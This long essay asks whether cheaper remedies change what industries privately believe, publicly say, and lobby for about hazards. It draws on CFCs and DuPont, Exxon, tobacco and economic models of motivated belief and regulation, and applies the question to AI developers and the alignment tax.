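# Do cheaper safeguards change what an industry believes about a risk? Ozone, acid rain, vehicle emissions and AI

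## The question, and how to tell belief from position

Industries that cause a hazard often dispute it while the remedy is expensive, and some stop disputing it once a cheaper remedy appears. The lower cost may change what people in the industry believe, since a danger is easier to accept when the remedy is cheap. They may instead have believed in the danger all along and felt free to admit it only once the remedy was cheaper. Or they may not have changed their minds, and only realized that a ban would help their business. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), whose developers have to decide how much to say about the dangers of their own systems while the methods for making those systems safe are still expensive and incomplete.

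Perhaps the most famous reversal came from DuPont, an American company and the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). CFCs were then the standard coolant in refrigerators and car air conditioners, and manufacturers also used them to blow foam and clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorine from CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that screens out harmful ultraviolet light. In February 1988, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. The chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March. He wrote that, for the moment, "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission ..." (reprinted in the Greenpeace paper *Du Pont*). On 24 March the company announced that it would phase CFCs out.

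In between, on 15 March 1988, a group of atmospheric scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent. Joseph Glas, head of DuPont's CFC division, wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company's stance had followed the best available science, which included findings like these. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that the real turning point came two years before the panel's report, when DuPont's managers saw that substitutes could earn more than CFCs did, and that the events of March 1988 only sped up a change already under way. Business schools still teach the episode as an open question. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) asks students why the company did not act in the early 1970s, and whether it should have behaved differently.

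Substitutes did not suddenly become cheaper, so a price drop cannot explain those three weeks. Days after the announcement, the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that replacements for the main uses were at least five years away and still had to pass safety tests. One promising solvent had recently proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. If cost influenced DuPont, it did so earlier, through what managers expected the substitutes to earn.

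### Belief, statement and lobbying

A firm's stance has three parts. Private belief is what the firm's decision-makers think the risk is. Stated belief is what the firm says in public about whether the hazard exists and how large it is. Lobbying position is which rules the firm supports, opposes or tries to change, whatever it says about the hazard. An acknowledgement is a public statement by a firm that its own product may cause the harm in question. It is a form of stated belief and does not by itself prove what the firm's decision-makers think or how the firm lobbies.

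At the oil company Exxon, private beliefs about global warming changed, but public statements did not change with them. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, collected the sixteen temperature projections they could find in the company's internal memos and its scientists' papers from 1977 to 2003, and compared them with the temperatures later recorded. Between 63 and 83 per cent were accurate. The average projection, 0.20°C of warming per decade, matched those of independent scientists. One of the projections came from a 1982 briefing that circulated widely among Exxon's managers. In public, the company played up uncertainty and disparaged climate models.

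Philip Morris changed its public position on smoking and addiction without a matching change in belief. In 1999, weeks after the US government sued the industry for fraud, the company altered its website to say that the evidence overwhelmingly showed smoking to be addictive. In 2000 it added that it agreed. Yet *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) reports that the industry had privately believed nicotine was addictive since the 1960s. Philip Morris's scientists thought nicotine was only one of several causes of smoking, and a panel the company convened in February 2000 still thought so. The company therefore conceded more about the role of nicotine in public than some of its scientists would have in private. The industry also kept lobbying against tobacco control.

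DuPont is the best example of a change in lobbying position, though an imperfect one. In September 1986, after arguing for years that new rules should wait for more research, the company issued a statement backing an international treaty to limit CFC emissions. It still saw "no immediate hazard" at current emission levels, and it expected the main scientific uncertainties to last for years, perhaps decades. Its account of the hazard barely changed while its position on regulation reversed. However, its own scientists had produced a more pessimistic forecast that June, so private belief may have shifted too.

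A firm's lobbying position may not even show which rules it would like. In *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences*, the political scientist David Broockman points out that political actors sometimes back a proposal they dislike because the likely alternative is worse. Maxwell and Briscoe found, for example, that DuPont favoured a watered-down treaty over the stricter American rules it expected without one. Broockman proposes tracing how actors' stated positions change as their strategic situation changes.

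### Cheap for whom?

A mitigation is any measure that lowers the risk, such as a substitute product, a filter on a chimney or a safeguard in software. Mitigation cost is what a firm gives up by adopting the measure, minus what it can recover through higher prices. The second half of that definition matters because people who call a mitigation "cheap" may mean that the maker can produce it at low cost, that the customer will hardly notice the expense, or that the maker will profit from it.

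Anyone who attributes the ozone treaty's success to cheap substitutes should specify whether they mean the cost of making them, the cost to customers or the profit for producers. The CFC substitutes were expensive to make. Each needed complex chemical engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, and Maxwell and Briscoe give projected prices of five to ten times those of the main CFCs. The difference for customers was small. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFC, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or less than 4 per cent. DuPont could also expect to profit from the substitutes. CFCs had become a bulk commodity with thin margins, but only a handful of large firms could make the replacements, so they could charge higher prices.

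This kind of profit depends on the law, because hardly anyone would pay several times as much for a replacement while CFCs stayed on sale. In its 1986 statement, DuPont complained that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentive to commercialise the alternatives, and estimated that with the right incentives it could introduce them in volume in about five years. A limit on CFCs would therefore lower the company's mitigation cost, perhaps below zero. This makes it hard to treat cost as the cause and lobbying as the effect, since a firm can lobby for the rule that makes its remedy profitable.

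In AI, the corresponding idea is the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of making an AI system safe, compared with an otherwise similar system that is not. The tax can be negative if the safer system also works better. Alignment researcher Jan Leike argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that firms in a highly competitive market cannot bear a significant tax unless everyone has to, and that even a 10 per cent tax on performance might drive away too many customers.

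Leike's argument is about what firms do. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* (2025), an essay from the company AE Studio, extends it to politics. Solar panels cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now cost less than 30 cents, and clean power went from a luxury to the cheaper option in many places. AE Studio hopes alignment research will make the same shift, so that policymakers stop equating "safety" with falling behind.

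If companies acknowledge a risk more readily when safeguards cost less, then an engineer who makes a safeguard cheaper also changes the politics. Developers would have less reason to play down catastrophic AI risk (the risk that AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control) and perhaps less reason to fight rules about it. If they don't, the engineer has still made the safeguard more likely to be used, but has not changed the argument over the danger. One of the essay's own examples suggests this second possibility. Georgetown, Texas, a traditionally conservative city, switched to renewable electricity in 2015 because wind and solar offered lower and steadier costs, and the switch did not require anyone there to change their mind about the climate.

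The AI industry's starting point is also unusual. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen*, which compares AI companies' research with the tobacco industry's, concedes that some leading figures in AI already stress the risks of what their companies build, though not necessarily from altruism. People in an industry can publicly overstate a risk relative to what they privately believe, as well as understate it.

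### What else could change a firm's stance

When a safeguard gets cheaper, other things are usually changing too. New science, expected regulation, competitors' actions, liability and public pressure can all shift what a firm says or lobbies for, and several may occur in the same month. Each possible cause leads to predictions about when firms will change position and which will change first.

| Cause | Order of events | Differences between firms |
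|---|---|---|
| Cheaper remedy | Firms shift after the cost falls, or after they come to expect a fall, even without a new finding | Firms with the best remedy to sell, or the least to lose, shift first |
| New science | Firms shift soon after a major finding, even if the remedy is still expensive | Firms that see the same finding shift at about the same time |
| Expected regulation | Firms shift once a rule looks likely and before it binds | Firms under the government that threatens to act shift before foreign rivals |
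| Competitors' moves | One firm shifts and others follow quickly, with no other event in between | Followers share customers with the leader |
| Liability | Wording changes around lawsuits, settlements and verdicts | Firms with the most exposure in court change most, towards admission or towards silence |
| Public pressure | Firms shift after press coverage or boycotts, sometimes before any law | Firms with household brands shift before makers of bulk ingredients |

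Dates alone rarely separate these explanations. DuPont announced its phase-out nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, which fits the new-science explanation. But the company's managers recognised that the panel's findings would bring tighter rules sooner, so the timing fits expected regulation equally well. Competition could have played a part too, since a DuPont vice-president was warning colleagues that other producers would publicly quit the business if DuPont did not. By August two of them, Pennwalt and Allied-Signal, had announced that they would leave, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. They may have been following DuPont, but they had also had five months to read the same science.

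Comparing firms helps more, but it can still be hard to separate public pressure from cost. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* that in April 1988 fifteen makers of foam food containers, under growing public pressure, agreed to drop CFCs by the end of the year, while DuPont had given no timetable. Public pressure could explain the difference, since shoppers handle egg cartons but never see a drum of refrigerant. Cost could also explain it, because the container makers had a substitute they could switch to within months and refrigerator makers did not.

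The tobacco cases show a similar limit. A federal lawsuit explains the date of Philip Morris's admission rather well, but it doesn't explain why R.J. Reynolds, a defendant in the same suit, kept grouping nicotine with caffeine and chocolate, unless the two firms' lawyers judged the danger differently. Outsiders can also find it hard to tell when companies expect regulation. In 1999 the tobacco companies were fighting the US Food and Drug Administration in court over its authority to regulate them, and *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence* describes how they were also preparing internally for regulation. An observer who knew only their public position would have dated the change in their expectations too late.

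### Evidence of private belief

Internal assessments come closest to showing what a firm thinks. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began modelling the effect of rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They concluded that production should not increase further, and senior management agreed. That agreement makes this good evidence, because a scientist's memo on its own shows only what the scientist thought. Such records have a weakness, though, because outsiders see only a selection of them. Elias and colleagues based their final analysis on 153 documents, warned that the archive is fragmentary, and had to set aside papers that the company withheld as trade secrets or lawyers' advice.

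Sworn testimony can reflect legal strategy more than belief, because the penalty for lying leads companies to involve lawyers in their answers. *Tobacco Industry Statements in the Department of Justice Lawsuit* (2002), a report by minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform, compares the answers that the five largest cigarette makers gave in the federal fraud case. Asked which diseases smoking causes, only Philip Morris said without qualification that it causes any. R.J. Reynolds said that cigarettes "may contribute" to disease in some people, and Lorillard distinguished between two standards of proof. All five companies had access to the same medical literature, so their answers probably differed because of legal strategy rather than because their executives held different opinions. Even Philip Morris, whose website by then called smoking addictive, avoided saying whether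 nicotine is addictive.

Testimony can also be true without showing why a company acted. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont manager, told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effect of the phase-out decision in the week it was made. That may be true, but the company had worked out the commercial side two years before.

Costly action is harder to fake, but it shows what a firm expects, which may or may not include the hazard. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes in the early 1980s. Official estimates of eventual ozone loss had just dropped to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the Reagan administration was reluctant to introduce new rules, so DuPont could have stopped because it thought the hazard was smaller, because it thought regulation was less likely, or both. Electronics firms later spent money to get rid of CFC solvents before they had to. One firm's environmental manager told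 Maxwell and Briscoe that "the writing was on the wall", which is a belief about regulation.

Anonymous staff surveys avoid some of this, because respondents don't have to defend a lawsuit or reassure customers. But most staff do not set policy, and people who think a product is dangerous may already have left the firm or never joined it. A survey is most useful when it asks the same questions before and after a remedy becomes cheaper.

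The disputes over CFCs, acid rain and vehicle exhaust are old enough for the records to be fairly good, but they cannot settle what caused what. Three cases are too few to separate six causes that tend to occur together, and firms within an industry watch one another, so ten firms that change course are not ten independent tests. In all three disputes, industry eventually adopted a workable remedy, which is partly why people remember them. A dispute in which the remedy became cheap but the denials continued would be at least as informative. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, warn against inferring that business shaped a law merely because the law matches business preferences. It is easy to make the same mistake by inferring that a cheap remedy made an industry cooperate merely because the two occurred together.

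The cases can, however, disprove simple rules. A firm that acknowledged a hazard while the remedy was still expensive would show that low cost is not necessary for acknowledgment. Low cost is not enough either if a firm kept denying a hazard after a cheap remedy was available. The most informative comparisons are between firms in the same industry and year that had access to the same science but faced different costs.

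## How the cost of a remedy can change what people believe

A cheaper remedy can change what a firm's leaders privately think only if the cost of acting on a belief affects the belief itself. In standard economics, a person works out how likely a harm is and then decides whether the remedy is worth its price, so a lower price affects only the second step. But it is unpleasant to believe that one's job or product is dangerous. Economists call a belief motivated when someone holds it partly because it is comfortable or profitable.

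### Choosing how much to worry

In a 1982 paper, *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*, George Akerlof and William Dickens built an economic model of cognitive dissonance. This is the discomfort of holding beliefs or wishes that conflict, such as thinking that one is at risk while wanting to feel safe. Akerlof and Dickens assume that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them. They also assume that people have some control over their beliefs, for instance by choosing which evidence to look at, and that people tend to keep a belief once they have settled on it.

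Akerlof and Dickens's main example is a worker in a hazardous industry. At first no safety equipment exists, so once he has taken the job, the worker gains nothing by being afraid and may as well decide that it is safe. Later, equipment well worth its price goes on sale, but workers who have persuaded themselves that there is no danger don't buy it. A former student of Dickens, writing on the economics website Econlib, describes these workers as fully rational people who deliberately choose to be irrational. Akerlof and Dickens used the model to argue for safety laws, since requiring the equipment can leave such workers better off.

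A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the price matters. Suppose the true chance of an accident is 10 per cent and an accident costs the worker 100, so going without equipment costs 10 on average. Fear is as bad for the worker as losing 100 times the believed chance, so believing the chance is 5 per cent is as bad as losing 5. The equipment prevents the accident completely and has a price of c, which the worker knows in advance. When it goes on sale, the worker will buy it only if the believed chance is at least c/100, because otherwise it seems to cost more than it saves.

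The worker can believe that there is no danger, feel no fear, skip the equipment and lose 10 on average. Or the worker can believe in just enough danger to buy the equipment later, which means believing that the chance of harm is c/100. That belief causes fear equivalent to losing c, and the equipment then costs another c. Any stronger belief would only add fear.

| Price of equipment | Cost of denial | Cost of believing just enough | What the worker believes |
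|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 6 + 6 = 12 | No danger |
| 4 | 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | A 4 per cent chance |
| 1 | 10 | 1 + 1 = 2 | A 1 per cent chance |

Denial stops being worthwhile once the price falls below 5. At a price of 4, the worker buys the equipment but still believes the risk is less than half its true size. At a price of 1, the worker believes it is only a tenth of its true size. So a cheap remedy can end denial without producing an accurate belief, and in this version further price cuts make the belief less accurate. Anyone who looked only at equipment sales would wrongly conclude that the workers had accepted the evidence.

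The worker also has to expect the cheap equipment in advance. Someone who expects never to get equipment is best off believing there is no danger, and because beliefs last, won't later pay even 1 for protection. If nobody expects the price to drop, beliefs may change mainly as new people arrive, who form their first view of the job when the cheap remedy is already available.

The threshold also depends on how unpleasant fear is. If the loss from fear were 400 times the believed chance instead of 100 times, believing just enough would bring a total loss of 5c, and the price would have to fall below 2. The remedy for a more frightening hazard may therefore have to be even cheaper before anyone wants to think about the hazard.

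### When the cost is uncertain

Belief in the risk falls as equipment gets cheaper because the model assumes that the worker knows the exact price beforehand and can believe in precisely the minimum risk that justifies buying it. *Motivated Health Risk Denial and Preventative Health Care Investments* (Schwardmann, 2017) drops that assumption. In its model, a person chooses what to believe about the risk of catching a disease before learning how much trouble the precaution will be, in discomfort, travel or willpower, on top of its price. Anyone who underestimates the risk will therefore sometimes skip a precaution that was worth taking.

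For a precaution that always works, Schwardmann's formula for the belief that suits the person best is:

believed risk = r/(1 − s) − s(h + p)/((1 − s)L)

Here r is the true risk, L is the loss from falling ill, p is the price, h is the most that the trouble could cost, and s is the weight the person gives to hope and dread relative to what actually happens. When s is 0, the believed risk equals the true risk. Suppose the true risk is 10 per cent and the loss is 100, as before, with s at 0.2 and h at 12. At a price of 3, the person believes the risk is 8.75 per cent. If the precaution is free, the believed risk rises to 9.5 per cent.

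In this model, cheaper prevention makes beliefs more accurate, but never completely accurate. A little optimism does almost no harm, because it rarely changes a decision, and it makes the wait more pleasant. Both models imply that an expensive remedy encourages denial, but their predictions differ for a cheap remedy that becomes cheaper still. Firms are probably closer to Schwardmann's case, since they seldom know years ahead exactly what a remedy will cost.

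The evidence for either model is indirect. Schwardmann cites field trials in poor countries where charging a small, affordable price instead of nothing cut take-up of mosquito nets by 75 per cent and of deworming medicine by 80 per cent. One would expect such steep falls if a higher price also made people think the danger was smaller. However, the trials measured take-up, not beliefs, and Schwardmann acknowledges that a more direct test would check whether beliefs about a risk vary with people's ability to act on it.

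An older experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, which Schwardmann also cites, did measure belief. Women who drank a lot of coffee were more likely than women who drank little to reject a study linking caffeine to cervical cancer. Among men, who could not get the disease, coffee drinking made no difference. Schwardmann suggests that heavy coffee drinkers resisted the study because they would have had to change their habits most. But they also had the most to fear if the study was right, so the result does not show whether they resisted it because they disliked the remedy or because they feared the disease.

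Some evidence from workplaces counts against widespread denial. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) cite earlier findings that workers' perceptions of risk rise with the actual risk in their industry. An Econlib article on job safety describes a survey of 496 workers in which everyone in the most hazardous industries thought their jobs dangerous, compared with only 24 per cent in the safest. Few workers seem to have persuaded themselves that there was no danger, though they could still have underestimated it in every industry while ranking the industries correctly.

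When workers do underestimate a danger, they may have no motive for doing so. In a review of research on workplace injuries, Seabury and colleagues describe studies in which construction workers and railway shunters overestimated the risks of unfamiliar or notorious tasks and underestimated those of routine ones. People who do something every day without being hurt stop noticing the hazard. If that is why workers underestimate a risk, cheaper safety equipment would not change their belief, because the price of the equipment did not cause it.

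### When denial spreads through an organisation

The worker in these models decides alone what to believe, but a firm's managers share meetings, reports and often a bonus pool. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) examines when one person's denial makes a colleague's denial more likely.

In the model, the members of a group all receive the same news about a joint project's prospects, and each decides whether to put effort into it. If the news is bad, each can accept it and stop, or find a way to disregard it and carry on. Disregarding it makes the wait for the outcome more pleasant but risks wasted or harmful effort. What each person eventually gains or loses depends partly on their own effort and partly on everyone else's. Nobody has private information, so people are not simply inferring something from what their colleagues seem to think.

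Whether people's denial encourages their colleagues to deny a problem too depends on whether carrying on after bad news still does some good. If it does, colleagues who ignore the news improve the situation, which makes the truth easier to face. But if carrying on does harm, they make the situation worse, and the truth becomes more tempting to ignore. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. When the effect is strong enough, the same people with the same evidence can settle into either shared realism or shared denial, and neither state breaks down by itself.

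Both outcomes are possible, for some strengths of hope and dread, when:

(1 − q)(H − B) < k(−B)

H is the project's value after good news and B is its value after bad news. The chance of good news beforehand is q, and k is the share of each person's payoff that depends on colleagues. If H is 10, B is −10 and q is 90 per cent, the left side is 2 and the right side is 10k, so a group can get stuck in denial once more than a fifth of each member's payoff depends on colleagues.

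Bénabou's main examples are financial firms, but the same arithmetic suggests how a remedy might affect the makers of a hazardous product. If a safeguard limited the damage from carrying on, so that B was −2 instead of −10, denial and realism could both be stable only if colleagues determined more than three-fifths of each person's payoff. If B was −1, they could not both be stable, however much of the payoff colleagues determined. Individuals might still deceive themselves if they cared enough about feeling hopeful, but the group could no longer get stuck in denial when realism would have been just as stable.

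The effect of worse news is harder to predict. Sufficiently bad news can end a group's denial, because the resulting mistakes become too harmful. But it can also push a realistic group into denial when its members' fortunes are closely tied. New scientific findings about a hazard might therefore have opposite effects on two firms in the same industry.

Bénabou expects shared denial to be most common where a complex new technology is usually profitable but carries a small chance of disaster, and where people cannot easily leave because their skills, pensions or reputations are tied to the firm. Beliefs also tend to spread from managers to subordinates, because subordinates suffer more from a manager's mistakes than the manager does from theirs. A safeguard that seems cheap to an engineer may do little to change a company's outlook if its leaders still expect to lose by admitting the danger.

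### Disliking the remedy

People may resist a remedy for reasons other than its price. Solution aversion means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Rode and Ditto (2021) point out, for example, that common climate proposals involve government intervention, which conflicts with a conservative preference for small government.

The best-known evidence comes from *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014), which reports four studies, three of them experiments with 120 to 188 participants each. In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy for dealing with the warming. Some participants evaluated a carbon tax or another form of regulation, while others evaluated a policy that relied on the free market, for instance through new green technology.

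Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that 55 per cent of Republicans who read about a free-market policy believed that temperatures would rise by at least the amount given in the study's statement, compared with 22 per cent of those who read about regulation. The type of policy made no difference to Democrats' answers. The researchers, Campbell and Kay, concluded that Republicans' doubts had more to do with opposition to regulation than with any difference in how much the two parties feared climate change.

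Another experiment concerned air pollution that damages the lungs, and the last asked about violent home break-ins. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen when the proposed solution was looser gun laws rather than tighter ones. This suggests that solution aversion is not limited to conservatives.

The climate result is striking, but the experiment was small. If the sample had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, split evenly between the two policies, 30 to 47 Republicans read each version. With 30 in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 10 to 56 percentage points. Campbell and Kay said that larger samples would give a clearer picture. The question also set a high threshold, so someone who expected temperatures to rise by 2.5 degrees would have counted as a doubter.

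Campbell and Kay varied the kind of remedy, not its price, comparing one that Republicans tend to oppose with one they tend to like. A carbon tax and a subsidy for green technology might cost a household the same amount and still provoke different reactions. Applying the finding to cost requires assuming that people react to an expensive remedy as they do to one they oppose on ideological grounds. That is plausible, especially for a firm, but the experiments did not test it.

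Surveys show that people who believe in climate change are more likely to support climate policy, but not whether the belief or the support comes first. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) asked Americans about either a cap-and-trade scheme, in which firms trade a limited number of emission permits, or a carbon tax whose revenue the government would return. Belief predicted support in every political group, somewhat more strongly among Republicans than Democrats. The obvious explanation is that people support a policy because they believe in the problem, but Van Boven and colleagues accept that some may doubt the problem because they oppose the policy.

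People may also accept a problem more easily when they feel able to afford a remedy. PsyPost's *Psychological link found between climate change denial and belief in free market* (2016) reported that Americans who think the economy is strong and stable may be more willing to accept the evidence for climate change. This is closer to an effect of cost, although confidence in the economy could reflect many other attitudes.

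A much larger experiment tested a similar idea with geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate system such as reflecting sunlight back into space. For *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015), the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues recruited 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Some participants first read about stricter limits on carbon emissions, some about geoengineering, and a control group about something unrelated. Everyone then judged the same scientific evidence on climate change.

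Participants who had read about geoengineering were less divided along cultural lines over whether the evidence was valid. Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that people see emission limits as a sign that industry has done wrong and must be restrained, but see geoengineering as a sign that human ingenuity can solve the problem, which appeals to those who admire commerce and technology. The experiment supports the general claim that people are more open to evidence when the remedy is more welcome to them, but it does not show that a lower price would have the same effect, because participants were responding to what the remedy stood for.

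Other attempts to make climate action attractive have changed beliefs less. In another American experiment, presenting it as an economic opportunity or a matter of national security, public health or Christian duty had little or no effect, while a message denying climate change reduced belief. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* that psychologists also disagree about whether stressing that a problem can be solved makes people more or less sceptical. Solution aversion probably exists, but the rise from 22 to 55 per cent is a poor guide to how much a better remedy would change beliefs.

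### When a small remedy seems sufficient

A cheap remedy can also make people less willing to support an expensive one. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested this with a green-energy default, which gives households renewable electricity unless they opt out. The default costs the public very little, but it reduces emissions by much less than a carbon tax would.

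Across six experiments, including one with people involved in making policy, participants supported the tax less when they also learned about the default. Hagmann and colleagues think the default gave people false hope that the problem could be solved without much sacrifice. Support for the tax no longer fell when the researchers told participants how little the default would achieve and presented the tax as less costly to the economy. Learning how little the default would achieve did not reduce participants' support for it.

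*Costly Distractions*, a 2023 paper by Hagmann, Loewenstein and two colleagues, suggests that attention also plays a part. It reports two experiments with 1,800 people, covering climate change, retirement saving and public health. Participants who learned about policies aimed at individual behaviour, such as awareness campaigns, became more likely to propose similar policies and to hold individuals responsible for solving the problem. Those who learned about taxes and mandates were more likely to look to organisations. These experiments varied the target of a policy rather than its cost, but the results are consistent with those of the carbon-tax experiments.

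Kahan and colleagues looked for a comparable effect, in which hearing about geoengineering would make people less concerned about climate change, but participants who read about it were slightly more concerned than the control group. Both sets of results can be right, because Kahan and colleagues asked about the evidence and the danger, whereas Hagmann and colleagues asked about a policy. The two teams also presented the remedies differently. The geoengineering article described a supplement to emission cuts, while participants could see the green-energy default as a substitute for the tax.

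A cheap remedy could therefore make it easier to believe in a hazard but harder to pass a strict rule. An executive might accept that a product is dangerous, adopt an inexpensive safeguard, and sincerely conclude that nothing more is necessary. The executive's view of whether the safeguard is enough would have changed, and that view could be wrong even if the view of the hazard was right.

### From individuals to firms

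Most participants in these experiments had no money at stake, so they could deny a risk without losing anything. A firm that misjudges a hazard can build the wrong factory or lose a lawsuit, and firms can pay specialists to assess hazards for them. Both models of individual denial imply that people deceive themselves less when their mistakes would harm them more, so one might expect firms to be more realistic than the public.

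Paying people to be accurate does not reliably stop their interests from shaping their beliefs. Bénabou describes an experiment that assigned participants to buy or sell at a future price and paid them to predict that price accurately. Their predictions still varied with what they stood to gain. Similarly, mutual fund managers traded more actively after a good year, as if they had become more confident in their judgement, but did not become correspondingly more cautious after a bad one.

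The American housing crash provides the closest evidence about people inside a hazardous business. Mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than real-estate lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries, and slower to sell when prices began to fall. They were spending their own money, so they probably weren't reassuring customers while privately expecting a crash. Analysts at the banks understood fairly well what a fall in house prices would do to the securities, but they thought such a fall was very unlikely. The banks kept many of the securities and lost heavily.

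This is evidence that people in an industry can sincerely underestimate a risk when their income depends on it. It does not show that a cheaper remedy would have changed their minds, because no remedy became available. Bénabou also noted that no one had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market. There were only case studies and official inquiries into disasters. Such inquiries cover organisations that failed, so we can learn little from them about how many others noticed the warnings in time.

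Industrial hazards also differ from the accident in Akerlof and Dickens's model because much of the damage from a factory or a product falls on people outside the firm, whereas the worker in the model suffers the accident personally. Suppose the firm in the earlier example would pay only 20 of the 100 that an accident costs, and its managers worry proportionally less. Denial would then cost 2 on average instead of 10, and the remedy's price would have to fall below 1, instead of below 5, before managers were better off believing in the danger. Stricter liability could therefore change what managers think even if the remedy became no cheaper.

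Political dislike of a remedy may carry over to firms more directly. Executives can have the same objections to regulation as the Republicans in Campbell and Kay's experiment, and the rules would also restrict their own business. A safeguard that is cheap to install might still provoke disbelief if it came with inspectors and reporting duties. Making it voluntary might make the hazard easier to admit, but firms could then choose not to use it. Executives might also change what they say for strategic reasons without changing their minds.

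Firms might instead adopt a remedy first and come to believe in the risk afterwards. Yang (2025) models how past actions shape later views and decisions, and gives the example of people who agree to a small favour and then become more willing to grant a larger one. A firm might install a safeguard because a customer asks for it, and its managers might only later come to think that the hazard justified the expense. A low price would still make installation more likely, but the change in belief could come years after the fall in cost.

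What managers believe may depend even more on which outcome would be more profitable for their firm. In the model in *Priors and Desires*, a change in payoffs is enough to change beliefs. For example, an optimist who decides to have a picnic becomes more confident of good weather, while one who stays at home has no reason to. By the same logic, managers whose firm sells only the hazardous product would tend to underestimate the hazard. If the firm had instead invested in a substitute that would sell only if the hazard was real, they could come to overestimate it.

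## How the cost of a remedy can change what firms say and lobby for

A cheaper remedy can change what a firm says about a hazard even if nobody in the firm changes their mind about it. Admitting that a product is dangerous can earn the trust of customers and regulators, and reduce the risk of punishment for hiding the truth. But an admission also gives legislators a reason to act, and the firm then has to pay for whatever they require. A cheaper remedy reduces that expense, so the firm risks less by admitting the danger.

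### When it pays to admit a hazard

Suppose that acknowledging a hazard is worth B to a firm and raises the chance of a binding rule by p, and that complying with the rule would cost the firm C. A firm that cares only about money will acknowledge the hazard when:

B > pC

If B is 3 and p is 0.3, a firm facing a cost C of 20 would gain 3 by speaking but expect to lose 6, so it stays silent. If C falls to 5, the expected loss falls to 1.5 and the firm speaks. The firm switches when C falls below 10, though its managers' view of the hazard could be the same throughout.

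C is the cost of the rule, which may be much higher than the cost of the remedy if the rule also brings inspections, delays or limits on sales. The term p is only the amount by which the firm's own admission changes the odds of the rule, so it is small when a law is already almost certain. With p at 0.1, the firm would admit the risk even at a cost of 20, so expecting regulation can lead a firm to do so while the remedy is still expensive.

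A cheaper remedy can also raise p, because legislators are more willing to require something affordable. If p rose to 0.7 as C fell to 5, the firm would expect to lose 3.5 by speaking and would stay silent despite the lower cost.

B can be negative, for instance when plaintiffs could use the admission in court. The firm will then stay silent however cheap the remedy becomes, unless it would profit from the rule. A firm that would profit has a negative C, so it has a reason to talk about the hazard even if nobody trusts it more for doing so, and perhaps a reason to exaggerate.

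### Why a firm may want a rule

A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs enough. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in 1983 as "raising rivals' costs". Suppose a rule forces every producer to adopt a remedy, and this raises the market price by 5 a unit. A firm whose remedy costs 2 a unit gains 3 on each unit it sells, while a rival whose remedy costs 8 loses 3. Without the rule, the first firm could not charge the extra 5, because its customers would buy from the rival.

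The political scientist Amanda Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), works out how large the advantage has to be in a market with two producers, each of which chooses how much to sell. If the rule is the firms' only source of costs and a is the highest price any customer would pay, each firm's profit is:

profit = (a + rival's compliance cost − 2 × own compliance cost)² / 9

A firm gains from the rule only if its rival's compliance cost per unit is more than twice its own. With a smaller advantage, the firm wins some of the rival's customers but loses more through its own higher costs. The table applies the formula to a leading firm whose remedy costs 2 per unit, with *a* = 40.

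| Situation | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 178 | 178 |
| Rule, rival's remedy costs 8 | 215 | 75 |
| Rule, rival's remedy costs 3 | 169 | 144 |

When the rival's remedy costs 8, the leader wants the rule and the rival strongly opposes it. If the remedy costs the rival only 3, the rival loses much less from the rule, but the leader now loses too, so both mildly oppose it. Kennard proves that making compliance cheaper for the lagging firm can sometimes lead to weaker regulation. Governments often give firms free permits or subsidies to win their support, but these could cause a law to lose its strongest supporter in the industry.

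Firms do not always know in advance whether a rule will help them. In 2004 Colorado's voters approved a minimum share of renewable electricity, which Xcel Energy, the state's largest utility, had opposed. Xcel then found that it could comply easily, while the standard placed a far heavier burden on its main competitors, which ran older gas-fired plants. Xcel gained market share, and in 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter standard. Kennard's explanation does not require Xcel to have changed its view of the climate.

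In a 1995 essay, Kenneth Oye and James Maxwell argued that environmental rules are easiest to establish and keep when the benefits go to a few producers and the costs are spread across many other people. The producers then have good reason to organise in favour of the rule, and hardly anyone has enough at stake to organise against it. Restrictions on CFCs fitted this pattern, because a few large producers stood to profit from substitutes while refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the cost. The main losers among producers were small firms, especially in developing countries, that could not make the substitutes.

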